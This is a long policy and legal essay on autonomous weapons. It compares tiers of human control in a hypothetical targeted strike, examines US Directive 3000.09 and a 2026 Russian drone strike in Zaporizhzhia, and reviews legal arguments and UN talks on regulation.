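Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, criticize the usual definition of an autonomous weapon for being broad enough to cover combat dogs and arguably soldiers. This breadth is a problem for anyone drafting a regulation, and it also makes the definition of little use for understanding delegation. A soldier and a loitering drone may both select and attack targets, but only the soldier can understand the purpose of the attack, refuse to carry it out and answer for it afterwards.

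### The strike on Haddan at five tiers

The table sets out five ways to divide the decision. The last column gives the outcome if every person involved does nothing further.

| Tier | Who the driver is | Whether he is a lawful target | Where he is | Whether civilians are near | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual: a person identifies and decides | Analysts and crew | Analysts and officials | Crew | Crew and targeting staff | No strike |
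| Nomination: a machine suggests a target | Analysts and crew, starting from the suggestion | Analysts and officials, starting from the suggestion | Crew | Crew and targeting staff | No strike |
| Approval: a machine identifies and a person approves | Machine, if the commander accepts | Officials, in the folder | Machine, if the commander accepts | Machine, if the commander accepts | No strike |
| Veto: a machine proceeds unless a person objects | Machine, unless an officer objects | Officials, in the folder | Machine, unless an officer objects | Machine, unless an officer objects | Strike |
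| Release: people set targets, area and time; a machine chooses when and whom to attack | Machine | Officials, before release | Machine | Commander, by an estimate before release | Strike at the first match |

Suppose the cousin is driving on the fourth morning. At the manual tier, the crew compare his build and walk with earlier footage and may or may not notice that he is not Haddan. Judging by the public record, the mistaken strikes in Kabul and Uruzgan were both at this tier.

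At the nomination tier, software has nominated Haddan because he often calls three known members of the group. People must still find out whether he builds bombs, and the crew must still recognise him. The software has no authority, since nothing happens until somebody adopts its suggestion, but it has considerable influence because analysts investigate the people on its list and nobody else in the district.

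At the approval tier, the software reports a 97% match between the driver and Haddan, gives the pickup's position and counts one person on the road. The commander accepts or rejects the whole report. The cousin survives only if somebody checks the match against evidence the software did not use. Officials settled Haddan's status earlier, in the folder, but if software also drafted the folder, the commander may unknowingly be approving the software's assessment of that status.

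The veto tier can have the same software, officer and picture as the approval tier, but the strike goes ahead unless the officer stops it before a countdown of, say, 60 seconds ends. If the officer is on the phone to another unit during the countdown, the cousin dies. At the approval tier, the strike would not have happened without the officer's approval, so the cousin would have driven on to the market.

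At the release tier, the commander sends a device over the district every morning for a week, with the blue pickup and Haddan's face as its target profile. People determined his status before the first flight. If he surrenders on Wednesday, he still matches the profile on Thursday. The device could also have a rule to hold off when it detects other people nearby.

In a signature strike, the machine at this tier settles status as well, because matching the pattern is what marks the people as fighters.

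A single strike can also mix tiers of human control. Officials might determine the target's status themselves, software might locate the target without review, and an officer might be able to veto the civilian count. The claim that "a human approved the strike" would then be true of only some parts of the decision.

### How authority moves without an order

A force can move gradually from one tier towards the next without anyone signing a new delegation, for example when approvals given in advance become broader. The general first approves a strike on Haddan, then on any bomb-maker from Haddan's group in the district, then on anyone the software scores above 95% as a bomb-maker. A person gives each approval, but the last one covers people the general has never heard of, and the software determines who they are.

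Shortening the time to object has a similar effect. An officer with ten minutes can replay yesterday's video or ask another analyst, while an officer with 30 seconds can look at only one frame. Both cases would count as a human veto under the rulebook.

The number of cases matters as much as the time for each. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check a match, and so can check 12 an hour, while the devices produce 20. At the approval tier, eight matches an hour go unapproved and the force loses some chances to strike. At the veto tier, those eight strikes go ahead unchecked. If 10% of the matches are wrong, about eight mistaken strikes go ahead unchecked every ten hours, even though the officer's formal powers have not changed.

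Lost communications stop a strike at the approval tier, because the approval never arrives. At the veto tier, the result depends on a setting chosen months earlier. If the device treats silence as consent, an enemy who jams the radio removes the veto and moves the strike to the release tier. If the device needs a continuing signal from the officer, jamming stops the attack. Commanders will feel pressure to treat silence as consent, since otherwise a cheap jammer could disable an expensive force. Outlook India rightly notes that a drone can navigate through jamming without being an autonomous weapon, because an operator may still select the target. But if that selection depends on the jammed link, the operator must make it before the drone loses contact, with less information.

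The default can also shift toward approval. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the supply of equipment that defends against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The official may still refuse, but refusing now takes more work than agreeing. The memorandum does not change the rules for using the equipment. The policy is reasonable for supply, because soldiers without defences may die while they wait. The same rule for strikes on named men would be much harder to defend, since the crew can usually wait for another chance.

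### How authority can return

Designers can also build in events that cancel the machine's authority or send the decision back to a person. Expiry is the simplest. Suppose Haddan leaves for the coast just after the device goes into use, and the cousin drives the pickup every morning. As in the earlier example, the software mistakes the cousin for Haddan 30% of the time. If the approval lasts one morning, the cousin has a 30% chance of being attacked. If it lasts seven, the chance is

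**1 − 0.7⁷ = 92%,**

assuming that the errors are independent from one morning to the next. The software is no worse on the seventh day than on the first. A fact behind the approval went out of date, and only a short time limit would have made somebody check it.

Losing track of the man should also cancel the approval. Tracking software can switch to another man without registering a loss, so canceling whenever the first man goes out of sight is safer.

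A drop in confidence is a useful trigger for returning the decision to a person only if the confidence score is reliable. If the system mistakes a pipe for a rifle with 94% confidence, the score would be too high to trigger a handover at most thresholds. Designers can add other triggers, such as a conflict between the face match and the phone's location.

If civilians appear, the device can break off the attack, but only if it detects them. A person watching a second, wider view could see some of what a zoomed-in camera misses, but would need a working link to the device to stop the attack.

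When someone finds an error, the force has to suspend every device running the same software until it knows the cause. This depends on people continuing to look for errors after the system enters service.

When a machine returns a strike decision to a person, that person may not be ready for it. An officer who has not been following a targeted pickup truck and gets the decision with 20 seconds left can do little more than guess. In a planned strike, the machine can simply hold fire if nobody takes over. But when a ship is defending itself against an incoming missile, holding fire may kill the crew.

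### Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons makes much the same distinction between attack and defence. The main document is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, made that point about the 2012 edition, and it remains true of the 2023 text.

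Since the directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, weapons in both the veto tier and the release tier are autonomous. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must select either an individual target or a "specific target group". The group must be discrete, so the operator can select a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank.

Most autonomous weapons need two approvals, each from three senior officials. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before the weapon enters service. They must verify that the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stops or gets new input from an operator. The weapon's authority to attack therefore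 expires, but the directive leaves commanders and designers to set any further limits for when the weapon loses track of a target or has low confidence. Before the weapon enters service, the officials must also confirm that somebody will monitor it for changes in its surroundings or data, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what they approved.

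Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by striking objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

No exemption from the senior review covers an autonomous weapon aimed at a person, so a device targeting Haddan would need that review even if an officer could veto the strike.

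The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or "systems that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion probably covers stand-alone software that lists suspects or matches faces for a crew who then fire an ordinary missile. If the same software is part of the weapon, the directive applies but the senior review does not. The line where heavy scrutiny begins is therefore between the approval tier and the veto tier. A force whose officers spend 20 seconds approving each match is on the lightly regulated side, although their approval may be little more of a check than a veto would be.

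The directive defines "unintended engagement" more narrowly than the term suggests, as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A strike on the cousin would count. But if the man in the folder does repair generators, his death would not obviously count, however wrong it was, because the commander intended to target him. A weapon could meet the directive's aim of minimising unintended engagements and still kill everyone analysts had listed by mistake.

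In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review at the request of one of the reviewing officials. The waiver does not remove the duties to test the weapon, review its legality and allow appropriate human judgement, because those appear elsewhere in the directive. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

It is hard to know how often the review has stopped a weapon. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a spokesperson told it in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or some had received waivers. In 2023 an official told civil society groups that he could not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The organization also complained that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon needs a review. The 2023 directive creates a working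 group that can advise on this, but only when an armed service or agency asks.

### Zaporizhzhia and what "selecting a target" means

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The *New York Times* investigated, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises its findings. Russian operators had sent the drone to that particular station. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* reports that onboard software then chose the exact object to hit, most probably propane tanks.

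The claim that a Russian drone chose its own target rests on evidence from wreckage and is plausible but not yet proven. Drones of this type carried a small commercial computer made by Nvidia and had no antennas for remote control. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that the missing antennas prove little by themselves, since a drone can fly a programmed route without choosing anything. The software is better evidence. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators could read it because it was not encrypted. The experts believe its makers trained it to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks. Some of this evidence concerns the type of drone rather than this flight, because the two intact drones that the journalists saw came from earlier attacks. The assessment also comes largely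 from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) called the drone "fully autonomous" in its headline. People chose the petrol station, and the software chose a propane tank there as the point of impact, much as a guided missile might home on the middle of a truck. The machine selected the target only if the tank, rather than the station, counts as the target.

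The American directive's wording is a good test of the idea, though the directive does not apply to Russia. It defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". If the operators had seen the tanks in a photograph and sent the drone to destroy those particular tanks, they would have selected a specific group, and the drone would arguably be semi-autonomous. If they had sent it to attack any propane tank it could find near the station, they would have chosen only a type of object, and the drone would be autonomous. The computer, the code and the flight could be identical in both cases.

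The two differ in what the drone would have done if someone had moved the tanks away that morning. If it would have attacked similar tanks in the next yard, the operators had not selected the target. Engineers could test this on a recovered drone.

The same ambiguity affects Haddan. At the release tier, a developer could argue that the commander had selected an individual target by name and the device merely found him, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous and exempt it from the senior review. The better reading is that the device selects the target, because the commander chose only a name and the device determines which man it belongs to. The word "identification" in the definition supports this reading, but the directive also lets semi-autonomous weapons identify potential targets if an operator keeps control over the choice. A rewrite should settle the point, since a counterterrorism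 force would want a weapon that searches for one man's face.

The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia are poor evidence that the software misidentified anything, because the drone missed and may still have recognised the tanks correctly. People decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, and they also had to decide whether the station was a lawful target. The drone had no radio link, so nobody could have called it off if they had seen a student running from it. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, but they do choose where it lands.

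The case is also relevant to a definition that a UN expert group agreed on in 2026. It covers weapons that can select and engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this definition is too broad, because debris from a weapon that attacks only objects can also kill people. But its breadth is useful here because it can include this drone, which was apparently looking for tanks and killed three people.

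### The rules in 2026

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Tan gives the deadline as 90 days, which matches the early September date in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No new edition was public by early December, so outsiders can judge American policy only by the 2023 text.

Congress may write some of it into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would make the senior review a statutory duty and require weapons to let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and report failures and near misses to a central store. Where there is no analyst to question, those records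 would give investigators much of what an analyst could have told them. The House committee's version is less detailed and gives the Pentagon more freedom. The Senate committee also largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Software companies have tried to set limits by contract. In January Hegseth ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang calls the Pentagon's response in February and March unprecedented coercion. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. That account gives no contract terms, so it does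 not show whether any of the eight secured a limit on use in weapons.

Even a limit that the Pentagon accepted would cover only some of the tiers. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would rule out the release tier and perhaps the veto tier, depending on what "fully" means. It would not affect the nomination and approval tiers, where the military reportedly used Anthropic's model in the Iran war. Permitting "any lawful use" would rule out even less, because lawyers agree so little on how much certainty the law requires.

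In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, including software that identifies targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their project in operations, four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after it entered service.

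A team that finds no risks in targeting software has probably not looked very hard, so the six that found risks are not necessarily bad news. The three that did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because if nobody watches a system in service, nobody will detect the error that should cause a commander to withdraw it. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common this is, and some were at an early stage. The principles also come from a memo, which is weaker than a directive, and most of the teams had at least begun to follow them.

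A staff shortage may explain some of the gaps. The office that helps teach these principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon fix the shortage and define the responsibilities of the office that oversees this work. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

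On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* says will build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. The command does not exist yet. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the President can create it himself, but the Senate would need to confirm its commander, and its budget powers may need a new law. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to nominate the commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October.

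The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Many unmanned aircraft have a human pilot on the ground, and the mission statement does not address who may approve a strike. The command could still indirectly affect who approves strikes. If it delivers ten times as many drones without more trained reviewers, each reviewer will have ten times as many to watch.

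## Whether identification may be left to a machine

If senior officials approve, Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon field a weapon that could search for Haddan, identify someone as him and attack that person without further human authorisation. Lawyers, soldiers and philosophers disagree about whether any force should use such a weapon. Supporters argue that machines may make fewer mistakes. Opponents argue that machines lack judgement, that the law assigns the decision to people, or that it is wrong to kill a person for matching a profile even when the match is correct.

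### Fewer mistakes

The argument for leaving identification to a machine is that it could reduce the number of innocent people killed through misidentification. If a machine would misidentify fewer people than a crew doing the same job, and the law allows its use, a commander who keeps the crew accepts deaths he could have prevented.

Machines must be compared with real crews. Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics usually measure machines against an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never acts from fear or anger. The strikes in Kabul and Uruzgan support his argument. But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose crews carry out 100 strikes a year and hit the wrong person in 5% of them. They make five mistakes. If a cheaper machine is wrong 2%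 of the time but lets the force carry out 1,000 strikes a year, it makes 20. A government could answer this objection by capping the number of strikes, though forces that buy cheap weapons rarely intend to limit their use.

Whether machines misidentify fewer people depends on what they are looking for. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood argues that in wars between regular armies, telling lawful targets from unlawful ones is often simple object recognition. The weapon has to recognise a tank or a uniform, and Wood says machines can already do both. Wood deals separately with conflicts in which fighters avoid uniforms, which include nearly every counterterrorism campaign. None of the published accuracy figures shows a machine outperforming a trained crew at telling such fighters from the civilians around them. Supporters can still defend using machines for the narrower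 task of matching one man whom officials have already approved as a target, because testers could measure how accurately machines do it.

Wood's main legal argument is that the rule of distinction governs how people use weapons and does not make a weapon unlawful because of its limitations. If an anti-tank weapon sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks, whether a commander may use it depends on whether such vehicles are likely to be nearby, what other weapons are available and how much destroying the tanks matters. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, both military lawyers, had concluded in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. Critics can answer that Additional Protocol I also forbids means of combat that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". A weapon that cannot tell fighters from shoppers seems to fit that description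 if someone releases it over a market. Wood could accept this objection, because it restricts where commanders may use the weapon without banning it everywhere.

Wood is less convincing about what an attacker has to notice. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot need not spot an incapacitated soldier whom an infantryman would see from a few metres away. Wood infers that a weapon is not illegal merely because it makes a person's status hard to determine. On its own, this inference would let a force reduce its duties by choosing a weapon that detects less. The duty to take precautions mostly prevents this, because a commander who could have sent a better observer may not have done everything feasible to verify the target.

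Even if a machine identifies targets more accurately than a crew, the two together might do better than either alone, because each could catch errors the other misses. Supporters of full autonomy can argue against this by citing the *Vincennes*, whose crew rejected a correct output, and Holbrook's experiment, in which people followed random advice. A fair test would compare the crew alone, the machine alone and both together under the same conditions. Without such a test, nobody can say whether adding a person makes a given machine's identifications better or worse.

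### Judgement of context

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes an order he gave in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but people should make them, because deciding whom to attack requires judging context, and computers only calculate.

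His examples show why context matters. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is much less to misread. A named-target strike also seems to need less judgement during the search, because officials have already decided that Haddan is a lawful target. But they relied on old information, and he may since have left the group or been badly wounded. Such a change is unlikely on any given morning, so the argument from context is weaker against a named-target strike than against a signature strike.

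Surrender is one change that machines might handle. The law protects a fighter who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and Wood argues that recognising this doesn't require reading his mind. Software can recognise a man laying down his weapon and raising his hands, and Wood says some existing systems already do. This is more useful in a trench than on Haddan's road, because Haddan doesn't know that a drone is above him and so has no occasion to surrender to it. The same would be true if a human crew were watching.

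Ramos says that computers compare pixels with learned patterns and produce probabilities without understanding. If a program reached the same answers as a careful analyst in every case, its lack of understanding would cause no deaths. A stronger objection is that the program will be used on cases unlike any it has learned from, because fighters deliberately disguise what they are doing. A person who sees something strange can stop and ask what it means, while a simple classifier gives it the nearest label, as with the irrigation pipe. Ramos also says that more data and computing power will not solve the problem, but that is a prediction about future software, and his experience in Khowst is little evidence for it. A commander choosing a weapon today has to judge it by what it can already do.

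The argument also assumes that people use their judgement well. Ramos's own case casts doubt on this, because all his sources agreed and he still got it wrong. He accepts that software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He could fairly reply that a machine given the same intercepts and sightings might have fired too. But Ramos was under attack, while the crew in Kabul had hours to watch the car and still misjudged it. The argument therefore supports keeping a person in the decision only if that person can really check the identification.

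### A duty addressed to people

Article 57 of the Protocol places the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The International Committee of the Red Cross takes this to mean that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon chooses its targets after activation, so people must judge beforehand whether every strike it might carry out, throughout the area and period of its use, would be lawful. They could realistically do this only for a narrow operation. The Committee would therefore limit the types of target such weapons may attack, and where, for how long and in what situations forces may use them.

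In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari, a law professor at Exeter, rejects part of this reasoning. He agrees that the duty binds people but denies that they must perform every part of it themselves, because article 57 doesn't say what instruments they may use. Sensors and software can do some of the work of verification, which he divides into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target falls into a lawful category, and confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one verified.

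The Red Cross accepts that machines may perform technical tasks, but holds that people must decide what is lawful. Sari doubts that anyone can separate the two, since a machine that matches an object to a profile is applying a legal category to a fact. They are easier to separate in Haddan's case than Sari allows, because officials decide that Haddan, who builds bombs for the group, is a lawful target, and the device only checks whether the driver is Haddan. Sari's objection is much stronger in a signature strike, because a device that matches people to a pattern of behaviour is deciding that they are fighters.

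Much of the dispute is about what people must verify. Sari argues that the duty applies to the particular person or object, because knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show whether the thing on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Military manuals support him. Norway's requires attackers to locate "the right person" and to identify him again if they lose sight of him. Under both the Norwegian and the Danish manuals, putting a name on an approved list does not complete the duty. Some categories may be an exception, because the feature that defines the target also identifies it. The Harpy, for example, confirms that it has found a hostile radar by detecting the emissions that define its target. But Haddan's face has no such connection with bomb-making, and only links the driver to a folder that may be wrong.

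If the duty concerns a particular target, people cannot complete it before an autonomous weapon has found one. Sari says the Red Cross must therefore either accept that machines may make some legal assessments or conclude that no autonomous weapon is ever lawful, which some scholars believe but the Red Cross and most states do not. A defender of the Red Cross could answer that the approval can be specific, covering one man on one road for one hour and ending if anyone else appears. The device would still have to match his face, so this doesn't fully answer Sari's objection, but it would leave the machine only a small part of the duty, and one that testers can measure.

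Sari argues that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine, the duty requires them to take part, other things being equal. A force may leave verification entirely to a capable machine only where the military advantage lost by involving people would far outweigh the added protection. Haddan drives to market most mornings, so a short delay would sacrifice little military advantage. Even on Sari's reading, the commander should usually have a person check the match, provided that the person can make the identification more certain.

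He also argues that a machine can follow the rule on doubt by holding fire whenever its confidence is below a set level. That works only if the confidence score is reliable.

### Whether anyone would be responsible

*Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, is the best-known statement of the worry that nobody would answer for a machine's mistake. Sparrow argued that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each killing, so nobody should use a weapon if neither the programmers, the commander, nor the machine can be responsible for the deaths it causes.

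Schmitt and Thurnher reply that people still decide how to program the weapon and when to use it. The June 2026 draft from the Geneva talks reflects the same view. In the passage Sari quotes, states and individuals remain responsible at all times "since responsibility cannot be transferred to machines".

Both sides are partly right, because a commander can be responsible for taking a risk without being to blame for every mistake that follows. A commander who releases a device for a week, knowing that it mistakes the cousin for Haddan 30% of the time, has taken an unreasonable risk and is to blame if the cousin dies. If the device had passed demanding tests in similar conditions and then failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, perhaps nobody is to blame. The same is true of some honest mistakes by crews, so Sparrow's requirement would rule out much ordinary warfare too.

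Finding out afterwards why a device chose one man over another remains a practical problem. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version of the Geneva experts' text dropped its references to explainability and traceability. Without them, a rule that people remain responsible will be hard to enforce.

### Killing by profile

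The remaining argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, objects to weapons that use sensors to target people because such weapons reduce people to data. On this view, people are owed better treatment even when an enemy may lawfully kill them, so states should prohibit these weapons.

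Targeting by profile may be no less respectful than using the weapons armies already have. Artillery kills people regardless of who they are, and a drone crew may see Haddan as a figure seven pixels wide. Supporters of a ban can reply that a human crew at least decides to kill a particular man at a particular time, and could change their minds. This reply has some force against a device that attacks anyone who fits a pattern. Haddan's case is different because officials have studied him as an individual for weeks and left only the final match to software, although nobody would have decided that he should die at that moment.

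The claim that accuracy makes no difference is harder to defend from the cousin's point of view. If the machine were wrong half as often as a crew, a ban would let more innocent people be killed in order to spare real targets an indignity. The convention under which the Geneva talks take place has a protocol against blinding lasers, which would prohibit even a laser that blinded only enemy soldiers. This shows only that states can ban a weapon however accurate it is, because the reason for that ban is the injury, and Haddan's death is the same whether a person or a program matched his face.

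The Red Cross calls for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. A commander might try to avoid the ban by giving the device a profile of the blue pickup instead of Haddan's face. The word "used" seems to cover this, because the commander would still use the device to kill a man. It is less clear whether the ban covers a weapon that targets tanks and kills the soldiers inside. The drone in Zaporizhzhia would probably fall outside the ban, since it was apparently looking for propane tanks.

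The Red Cross also argues, according to Sari, that a person's legal status depends on context and values, which a generalised target profile cannot capture. This argument does not depend on dignity, so people who think the dead have no interest in how the attacker identified them can still accept it. A ban on weapons that carry profiles of people would also be easier to enforce than a rule that allowed them in places such as deserts. An inspector can check whether a weapon carries such profiles much more easily than whether commanders have used it only where nobody else was around.

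### A desert, a market and a lost signal

The arguments lead to different conclusions depending on where the strike would happen and who is nearby. In each of these cases, officials have approved Haddan as a target, and the device could attack him without further permission.

| | Alone in a desert | In the market | Signal lost and a stranger nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes | Allows it if tests show that the machine does better than a crew | Needs a much lower false positive rate | Does not settle whether to risk the stranger |
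| Judgement of context | Little objection | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Duty to verify | May allow it under a narrow, recent approval | Very hard to satisfy | Requires the device to hold fire |
| No killing by profile | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it |

In the desert case, Haddan has stopped the pickup and got out. The device has strongly matched his face and walk, using software that testers have also tried on the cousin, and nobody else is around for miles. Only the objection to killing by profile clearly rules out the strike, so the case separates people who object to machines' mistakes from people who object to machines killing anyone. But a commander has little reason to leave this decision to the machine, because the signal is working and Haddan is alone, so a person could check the match without losing him. On Sari's reading, the commander should ask for that check if it would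 add confidence.

In the market, the device has to pick Haddan out of a crowd, which makes false matches much more likely. Even if it finds the right man, somebody still has to decide whether the expected harm to the baker and his customers would be excessive. Sari points out that nobody can make this assessment until the weapon has chosen its target, and reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply. He says present AI cannot make the value judgements that proportionality requires. The device could send its pictures back to a person or break off the attack. A more accurate face match would not remove the need for a proportionality judgement, because the main problem would be the risk to the people standing next to Haddan.

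In the last case, set again in the desert, the commander has approved a strike on Haddan alone, but the signal fails, and then a motorcyclist pulls up beside Haddan. The match is as good as it was before. Supporters of the argument about fewer mistakes usually count only misidentifications, and the motorcyclist's death would not be one, because the device would not have taken him for the target. To extend the argument to his death, they would have to show that the machine also judges harm to bystanders better than people do.

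The Red Cross expects whoever activates a weapon to allow for foreseeable changes, and another traveller on a road is easy to foresee. The approval should therefore have specified what the device does if one appears. Sari describes three ways to handle such a decision: return it to a person, let the machine make it, or program the machine to disengage. The decision cannot return to a person because the signal is lost, and current software cannot be trusted to weigh the harm, so the device should disengage.

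Sari warns that a rule like this would make autonomous weapons much less useful. Haddan would get away, and his group might learn to protect him with a jammer and a companion. In a planned strike, the force can accept that outcome and try again. But if he were driving a truck bomb towards a barracks, holding fire could let him kill the soldiers inside. The force would then have to weigh the motorcyclist's life against theirs, which the device still could not do.

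### Where states stand

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands chaired the group and revised its draft over successive sessions.

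The June 2026 draft, which Sari quotes and summarises, says that human judgement and control are needed to uphold compliance with international law. It does not require constant, direct control, because the appropriate level depends on the operational context and on what the weapon can do. It also requires forces to operate such weapons under a responsible chain of command, which includes "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". That phrase could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, as the Red Cross argues, or only that a person must answer for how the assessment is made. Several delegations objected that the idea of human control was too vague and did not clearly reflect existing law.

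The June draft might not cover a device that hunts for Haddan. It excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" for it. A government could argue, as it could under the American directive, that officials did this when they approved Haddan by name. Counterterrorism forces have an interest in keeping that ambiguity.

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says the final text still affirms the need for human control and judgement and restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law, but that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version lost its references to predictability, reliability, ethical considerations, and the design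 and development of weapons, as well as to explainability and traceability. It also covers only international humanitarian law, another name for the law of armed conflict, whereas the draft covered international law as a whole. If the critics are right that no armed conflict exists in cases such as the strikes on alleged drug boats, humanitarian law does not apply to those strikes, and an instrument confined to it would add nothing to the rules on them.

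Support for binding rules grew during the autumn. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. By the middle of the review conference in November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots put the figure at 98 by its own count, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly. That number may be higher partly because an "instrument" does not have to be a treaty.

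Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prohibit or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Opponents of new rules generally say that existing humanitarian law is enough. That law does apply to these weapons, but lawyers disagree about how much certainty it requires of an attacker and which parts of verification it allows a machine to perform, so the claim that it is enough is hard to accept.

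The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate". The experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal form in 2028, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). It may or may not become a binding protocol. The Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

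The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. It repeated its call for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest, Anews reports. Campaigners have suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. A treaty negotiated there could be stronger, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the countries now resisting binding rules could stay out.

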